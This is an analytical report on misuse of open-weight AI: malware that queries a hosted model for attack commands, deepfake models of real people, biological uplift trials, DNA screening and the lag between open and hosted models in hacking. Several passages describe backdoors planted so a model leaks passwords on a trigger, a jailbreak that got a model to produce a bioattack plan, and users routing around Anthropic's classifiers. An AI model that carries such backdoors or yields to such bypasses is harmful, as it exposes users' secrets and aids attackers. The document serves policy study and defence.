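In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported an attack in which malware called LAMEHUG used an open-weight model. The attackers sent emails from compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). With moderate confidence, CERT-UA attributed the malware to APT28, a Russian government hacking group.

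The emails went to government bodies and carried the malware in a compressed file, The Hacker News (2025) reports. One version was named to look like an uncensored AI image generator. When opened, the program used Hugging Face's API to send written task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of hacking methods, the model returned one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents. The malware ran these commands and sent the results to the attackers' server.

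The model's size may explain why the attackers used a host. The memory formula gives 64 GB for its 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, and 16 GB at 4 bits. Both files are too large to email, and few office computers could run the model without the user noticing.

Because the malware depended on Hugging Face, the company could disrupt it by cancelling its access keys, and a ministry with no need for Hugging Face could block connections to the site. Neither would know in advance which requests were malicious, because a request for a command that lists a computer's files looks like ordinary system administration.

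The attackers already ran a server to receive the stolen files, and they could have rented another for the model. They could also have done without a model, because the descriptions in the malware were fixed and a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. Generating new commands each time might help malware avoid detection by varying the text. But LAMEHUG mainly shows that a hosted open-weight model can become part of an attack, and it provides little evidence of how much the model added.

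### Microsoft and Nvidia on who supplies the missing controls

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published a joint paper on what organisations should do to run open-weight models safely. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies warn that an organisation running a model on its own infrastructure may have to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle. The paper lists 30 types of risk in five categories, from cybersecurity to bias.

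The paper recommends that organisations find out where a model file came from before they test how it behaves. Somebody may have altered the model before it reached them, perhaps weakening its safeguards without affecting its performance. The original publisher can attach a cryptographic signature, which lets recipients check that the file hasn't changed. Organisations should record a missing signature as an unresolved risk.

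Testing alone may miss deliberate tampering. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. The altered model leaked a software project's passwords and keys when it encountered a particular trigger. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has little chance of finding either backdoor. A signature would expose a change made after publication, but it can't show that the original developer was trustworthy.

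Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Many use a format called Pickle, which can run code when someone opens the file, and attackers have exploited this. Download platforms can scan for malware, but researchers at the security company F5 warn against treating the scans as a guarantee.

For models already in use, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend controls that an organisation can update quickly, such as input filters, limits on use and human review. They reason that retraining and redistributing a model may take longer than attackers need to find a new technique. On 1 December, Nvidia followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for testing models and reducing the risks.

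This is sound advice for a bank with a security department. A small company may have nobody to follow it, and could be safer with a host that runs the filters. Microsoft and Nvidia also have a commercial interest in customers seeing the risks as manageable. These controls don't restrain criminals who run their own copy.

### Models of real people

Sexual imagery is probably the best test of these chokepoints, because people have tried to intervene at almost every step. The victims are mostly women and girls, and many are at school. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school.

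A lot of this imagery can be traced to a few open-weight image models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, is small enough to run on a home computer. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train it, contained child sexual abuse material. They recommended that, where possible, sites stop distributing versions of the model without added safety measures. Runway, which had published the model on Hugging Face, deleted it from the site in August 2024, but other users uploaded copies. A few months later, Hawkins and colleagues found that the model was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

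Some of those downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly, so the number of people who downloaded the model is much smaller. But the withdrawal didn't make the model hard to get, even on the site Runway had removed it from.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, reported in October 2023 that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month, though not all of them were illegal. The charity warned that offenders could download the models and everything else they needed, then work offline, where nobody could detect them. Its takedown requests to websites don't affect images stored on someone's own disk.

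To make images of a particular person, people usually add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that adjusts how an existing image model behaves without changing its original weights. Hawkins and colleagues found that someone can make one in as little as 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Anyone can then use the file with their own copy of the model.

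Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Almost all were meant to produce realistic images of a real person. Some of those people were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted women. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model, and reached nearly 2,400 in December.

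Some models of real people are meant for purposes other than making sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of models of real people as "sexy" and far fewer as nude, but Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders left out such labels to stay within the site's rules.

### What platforms' rules achieved

At the time, Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its pages, but did not clearly ban the models that could make them. An uploader could therefore illustrate such a model on Civitai with a fully clothed portrait, and the people who downloaded it could use it to make sexual images.

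In a closer study of popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models, Hawkins and colleagues classed 197 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face (about 4%) and 1,884 of the 10,191 on Civitai (18%) as deepfake models. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but Civitai also specialises in image models, and the researchers looked only at LoRAs there, the type most deepfake makers use. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have searched for violations. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent, so all 197 models on Hugging Face probably broke its rules. Together they had about 78,000 downloads a month.

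Civitai's handling of child sexual abuse material suggests a platform can do much better when it tries. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making such material and was removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for producing realistic images of children. Offenders may have moved to other sites, but they couldn't use the largest public collection of image models to find each other's work.

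A platform that wanted to act against deepfakes of adults would also have had a manageable number of accounts to deal with. All the "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half of the accounts had uploaded only one model each, and the other half, around 1,400 accounts, had uploaded 96% of the total. Banning those 1,400 would have cut off most of the supply for a while, although their owners could have opened new accounts. Hawkins and colleagues recommend such bans and suggest that platforms ask for evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person.

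### Payment pressure on Civitai

In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site because of its adult content. Within days Civitai banned models and images of real people, citing payment companies' demands and new laws.

The uploaders had little money at stake. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that all the deepfake models on Civitai had together earned about $1,500 in tips. Cutting off payments to uploaders would have changed little, but the site needed card payments to fund its staff and servers.

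The ban removed the models from the site where most people looked for them, but not from the internet. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about one for every seven "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Some of the others may still exist in private collections, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

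Payment companies are an effective chokepoint for businesses that need them, but they are awkward to rely on. They decide in private which businesses to serve, and they are not accountable to voters. They mainly care about their own legal and financial risk, so they may also cut off sites with lawful adult material. They have no influence over people who share files for free.

### The companies behind "nudify" services

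Most people who want a fake nude image upload a photograph to a "nudify" website or app. The operator may use an open-weight model, but it still depends on ordinary suppliers for hosting, sign-in, payments, and the advertising or search results that bring in customers.

In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify websites and found that most used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. Many also let people sign in with a Google account. These suppliers serve millions of customers and can't inspect every site, but they can act when someone reports one, without needing to know which model it runs.

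Removing one site probably has only a brief effect, because the operator can return under a new name with a different host. But with each move the operator loses money, customers and search rankings, and old links stop working. Nudify services exist to make a profit, so they are easier to discourage than volunteers who share models for free.

### A hosted model did similar harm

Keeping the weights private doesn't by itself prevent this kind of abuse. From late December 2025 into January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and the images appeared in public replies. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January, as regulators in several countries responded, it said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

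xAI had all the controls of a hosted service, but it had not set strict enough limits before the abuse began. The hosted model was also easier to misuse than Stable Diffusion, since a user only had to type a reply on a site they already visited, and the same site then distributed the image. What hosting gave xAI was the ability to stop the abuse on its service once it decided to.

### What fell and what moved

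The table separates what each intervention reduced from what it shifted elsewhere.

| Intervention | What fell | What moved or continued |
|---|---|---|
| Runway deletes Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, 2024 | Downloads from Runway | Other people's copies on Hugging Face had over 3 million downloads a month |
| Civitai blocks models for making child sexual abuse material | Public supply on Civitai | Any exchange in private groups, which outsiders can't count |
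| Civitai bans models of real people, 2025 | Public supply on the largest site | Over 5,000 models reappeared on Hugging Face, and earlier downloads still worked |
| A supplier drops a nudify site | Use of that site, at least briefly | The operator can return with another supplier |
| xAI restricts Grok's image editing, 2026 | The requests that xAI blocks | Users can turn to nudify services or models on their own computers |

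The table covers only the supply of models and services because, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, nobody has figures for how many images people make on their own machines. A fall in downloads could mean fewer victims, or the same number of victims and more images made with files people already have.

Removing models from popular platforms can still help, even if the models move elsewhere. A committed offender will follow a model from Civitai to a private archive, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the first few searches fail. Hawkins and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the recent growth came from deepfakes becoming easy to make. Restricting convenient tools may therefore prevent more harm than the number of surviving files suggests, but there are no good measurements of this.

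### Laws against the images and the tools

Lawmakers began by regulating distribution. Hawkins and colleagues write that Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, and that critics objected to this gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have a procedure for reporting and removing illegal content. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a process to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

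These laws apply to the image, so they work equally well whether it came from Grok, a nudify app or a model on someone's laptop. But the victim usually has to find the image first, and by then other people may have copied it. Some of the abuse also happens in private chats that no platform moderates.

An EU ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. It should be easiest to enforce against companies that offer nudify services to Europeans, because their websites can be blocked and their payments stopped. Authorities are unlikely to notice someone who already has Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LoRAs at home unless that person shares what they make.

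## Biological misuse: how much materials, skill and screening still hold back

A model can generate a sexual deepfake by itself, but it cannot make a biological weapon. Someone still has to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the result. People who think the risk from open weights is overstated often point to these steps, because they remain necessary even when the developer can no longer enforce its filters and account checks.

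| What an attacker needs | What a model can supply | What it can't supply | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Explanations, summaries of research, designs | Proof that any of it works | Those who control access to sensitive data |
| Materials | Help with finding and ordering things | The materials themselves | DNA suppliers and equipment makers |
| Laboratory skill | Instructions, and advice when something fails | Practice and a working laboratory | Universities, employers and safety inspectors |
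| Release | Help with planning | The act itself | Police, intelligence agencies and health services |

Models help most with information. The security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, which then produced a detailed plan for a biological attack, CBS News reports. That doesn't show the plan would have worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) similarly says that someone has to physically make and test biological designs to find out whether they are useful. Filtering the training data can keep some information out of a model, but it doesn't change the other three needs.

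### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They attempted five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

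The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

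The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with the models and five without them. The table compares these results with what the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, and with what subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) expected.

| Share completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
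| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Everyone had overestimated both the novices and the models. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval extends below 1, the models may have made no difference or even made success less likely, although the analysis put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%. Multiplying the figure by itself for each task in a sequence would overstate the benefit, because the same analysis gave only 1.32 for the three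 core tasks together. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

There were other signs of a modest benefit. 68.8% of people with the models succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. People with the models also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

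### Why the models helped so little

One possible explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model that writes better answers may not help a novice much more.

But the models also often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and a novice may not know enough to notice. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Model errors are a less reassuring barrier than tacit knowledge, because developers can reduce them by making better models.

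The trial therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that mid-2025 models didn't greatly increase the number of novices who could finish complicated laboratory work in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer mistakes, people are getting better at using them, and other companies can build tools around them.

The trial's models ran without safety classifiers, much as a downloaded model does. Hugging Face estimates that open models trail hosted ones by two to five months, which suggests that the best open models of late 2026 are more capable than those the novices used. Nobody has published a similar trial with these newer models.

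Automation may also reduce the need for laboratory skill. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. People still had to keep the laboratory running. A company that rents out such a laboratory can check its customers, so automation could also create a new point of control.

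The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, since the researchers provided both. Participants also did the tasks separately, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real work. Completing all three core tasks was therefore still far from carrying out a whole project alone.

### People who already have training

Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so their results provide little evidence about experts. A trained person can ask more precise questions and reject a bad answer. Written tests, such as those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, may be a better guide to how much a model could help an expert than to how much it could help a beginner.

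In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A state laboratory already has materials and trained staff, so the barriers that stop a novice hardly affect it. A model may help such a group mainly by saving its experts time.

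Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. If a developer published the weights of a model with the same abilities, any laboratory that could afford the hardware could run it, including those in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

### What Anthropic found by monitoring Claude

Scientists in such countries are already using hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform. It describes the researchers as working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant any harm. It withholds the names of their institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

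The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments.

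The platform's operator returned within days. It then changed its software to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models instead of Claude. So monitoring exposed the network and Anthropic's response disrupted it for a while, but neither stopped the research.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Classifiers block this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used its weakest models, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. A developer that publishes a strong model's weights can't steer people towards a weaker model in this way.

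The classifiers let through most of the work in the other three cases. One person used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Two others studied toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. It says a classifier can't reliably judge intent in technical research that has both good and bad uses, and concludes that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have verified.

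This conclusion suits a company that sells hosted models, but the cases support it. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Distinguishing these from the worrying ones required knowing who the users were and what they had asked over time. The first platform had also tried to hide its users' prompts by using a service that didn't retain data.

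If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no warning to pass on to other AI companies and governments. Some users may already split their work between hosted and downloaded models. In an unrelated case in the same disclosure, someone developing electronic warfare software used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network, and Anthropic could not directly see what that model did.

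### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers commonly order custom synthetic DNA from specialist companies. This gives the companies a chance to stop a dangerous project whether the customer used Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all. To screen an order, a company uses software to compare it with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also verifies the customer's identity and checks that they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

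A university scientist might order a sequence from a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. Screening software should flag the order, and the supplier can confirm the scientist's position and purpose before filling it. The supplier should refuse the same order from a stranger who can't explain it.

The industry began screening voluntarily. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a shared screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how a later executive order made screening a condition of federal funding, before another order in 2025 left the policy uncertain.

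The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, the US standards agency, and keep records for at least eight years. They must also check customers and report suspicious orders. The policy will be in full force in October 2027.

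It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. Because these machines could let a laboratory avoid the supplier's checks, they must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Limited offline use is possible under conditions that NIST verifies. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

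The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and the suppliers that do screen have to compete with it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a related bill. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June.

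The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but they will have no force until the European Parliament and member states adopt them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

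Coverage matters because a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier. Even if 80% of suppliers screened perfectly, a buyer who knew which ones didn't could order from the other 20%. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio say that by 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want enough uncertainty about who screens that malicious buyers can't easily identify the weak suppliers, and they want legitimate customers to still be able to get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

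### Repairing the screening software

In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer tests, but they had not shown that the designs would be dangerous. The software's makers wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared in the journal Science, Hindustan Times reports.

A supplier can install a screening update and apply it to every later order, a considerable advantage over safeguards in published weights. But the update helps only if suppliers install it, and new design methods will require more updates.

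Under the new US policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the software and the suppliers with simulated attacks. NTI points out that NIST needs funding for this work. NTI also wants Congress to authorise tests against AI-designed sequences, and it recommends reviewing the rules every two years. The executive policy requires a review only every four years, and a future administration can change the policy.

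### Amodei's case that attack is faster than defence

In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei gave biology as his main example of why wider access to AI may not favour defenders. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

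He reasons that an attacker has to succeed only once, whereas defenders have to develop a countermeasure, test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. A better model might speed up developing the countermeasure, but it can't build factories or vaccinate people.

One reply is that the argument depends on materials being widely available, which screening is meant to prevent. It also depends on a model making up for missing laboratory skill, which the models of mid-2025 mostly failed to do for novices. Neither point is very reassuring about a well-equipped state programme, but such a programme could also do a lot without a published model.

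Public health measures are worth having even if Amodei is right about the speed of attack. Disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment and spare vaccine capacity help with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so the money isn't wasted if nobody attacks. Surveillance and protective equipment can also limit the damage before a vaccine arrives. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework includes measures to help society withstand biological threats.

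These measures don't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model. A barrier that stops 99.9% of phishing attempts nearly solves the problem, because each attack that gets through harms relatively few people. But if attackers are trying to start a pandemic, the one attempt in a thousand that gets through could kill millions. Even a small increase in the number of capable attackers could therefore outweigh a large benefit from publishing the weights, and nobody can estimate that increase precisely.

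Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions. Testing a model's knowledge takes days or weeks, but Hong and colleagues showed that good scores may overstate how much the model helps a beginner in the laboratory. Their trial lasted eight weeks, and they published the results six months after it ended. A developer that wanted evidence like this before publishing the weights would have to hold them back for months, while competitors released newer models.

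## Cyberattacks: whether defenders can use the months before open models catch up

A model with the right software tools can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, whereas a biological attack takes materials and laboratory skill that a model can't supply. The main obstacle to a cyberattack is the target's security, which improves as researchers find flaws and companies fix them. Publishers are unlikely to filter attack skills out of their models, because that would also make the models worse at programming. So the harm a new open-weight model can do depends a lot on how many flaws defenders have fixed by the time its weights are released.

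This makes the adaptation window especially important in cybersecurity. The idea builds on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), in which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them gets harder as more developers catch up. They wanted governments and companies to also reduce the harm a capability does once many people have it. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that the time to prepare is limited, because the first model with a new capability is expensive to build but others can soon match it for much less. She called the period in between an "adaptation buffer" and urged governments to use it to prepare.

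These months help defenders only if some of them have access to the stronger hosted model, use it to find flaws, and get those flaws fixed before attackers can get the same help from an open model.

### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers measure the gap between open and hosted models by giving them the same tasks, finding a hosted model that did about as well as the open one, and calculating the time between their release dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

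The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest would normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

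The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. From these comparisons, the institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

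Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap between open and closed models had averaged four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its research summary, *Open-weight models*, adds a later estimate for cyber skills alone, based on GLM-5.3. Both AISI and the US government's CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

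| Measured by | Open models | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests | 4 months |
| NIST, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
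| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |

NIST and Epoch AI disagree by two or three months on how far behind the same model is, so nobody should plan around an exact figure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. But it adds that private testers may run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose versions can perform worse, which would make the gap look too large. AISI thinks its own set-up also slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune them for the tasks.

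These figures all describe existing models. AISI warns that its result can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber skills that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and AISI reported that it finished in three of ten attempts. If open models are four to seven months behind, the first open model would do the same between August and November 2026, counting from April.

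Kimi K3 reached this point slightly early. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later did. An open model therefore reached this milestone three to four months after Mythos Preview.

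| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (hosted) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (open) | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (open) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best US models, as of July 2026 (hosted) | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

One success in ten is a lenient definition of catching up. Kimi K3 also did badly on ExploitBench, where a model has to build an exploit, or working attack, for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

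The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for the gap. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, filters on hosted models can lengthen the adaptation window by keeping some skills out of competitors' training data. But the accusation is unproven, and the effect would disappear once a developer trained for hacking directly.

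GLM-5.3 went further within weeks. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and published the weights in early September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they note that CAISI's own assessment also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

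On this measure, an open model took about five months to nearly match Mythos Preview, which is within AISI's range. Hosted models had improved by then. The Straits Times reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. In a similar but not identical assessment, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, open models would match it between January and April 2027.

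These tests are easier than most real attacks. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and a route through it definitely exists. Setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gives it a way in. A small hospital might have such a network, but a bank with staff watching for intruders probably doesn't.

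### What defenders did with the time

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Mozilla fixed security bugs in its Firefox browser much faster after it got early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026, including one that was 20 years old, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. The count doesn't show how many of these bugs attackers would have found or used, but each one that Mozilla fixed before September was one fewer for attackers to find with GLM-5.3 in an up-to-date browser.

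Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 also gave defenders a head start, but a much shorter one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with Anthropic and OpenAI's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai also released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

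Two weeks may be enough for a large software company to search its most important code, but it is unlikely to be enough for the company to fix what it finds and for its customers to install the fixes. *A year to fix security*, a post by the software developer jyn, makes a similar point about the longer programmes. It argues that AI can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part left is installing the repairs on the machines that need them.

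### How long updates take

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in equipment at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls and the gateways that employees use to log in from home. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median repair took 32 days. These figures predate the models discussed here, and organisations may have sped up since, but they give an idea of the usual pace of repair.

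Suppose a defender with early access takes 30 days to find a flaw and the software's maker takes 60 days to release a fix (both numbers are invented), and a customer takes Verizon's 32 days to install it. The total is 122 days, or about four months. If open models are seven months behind, the customer has the fix about three months before attackers have the new model. If they are four months behind, the two arrive at about the same time. The margin is smaller for flaws found later. A flaw found in the fifth month won't be fixed on this customer's machines until the eighth.

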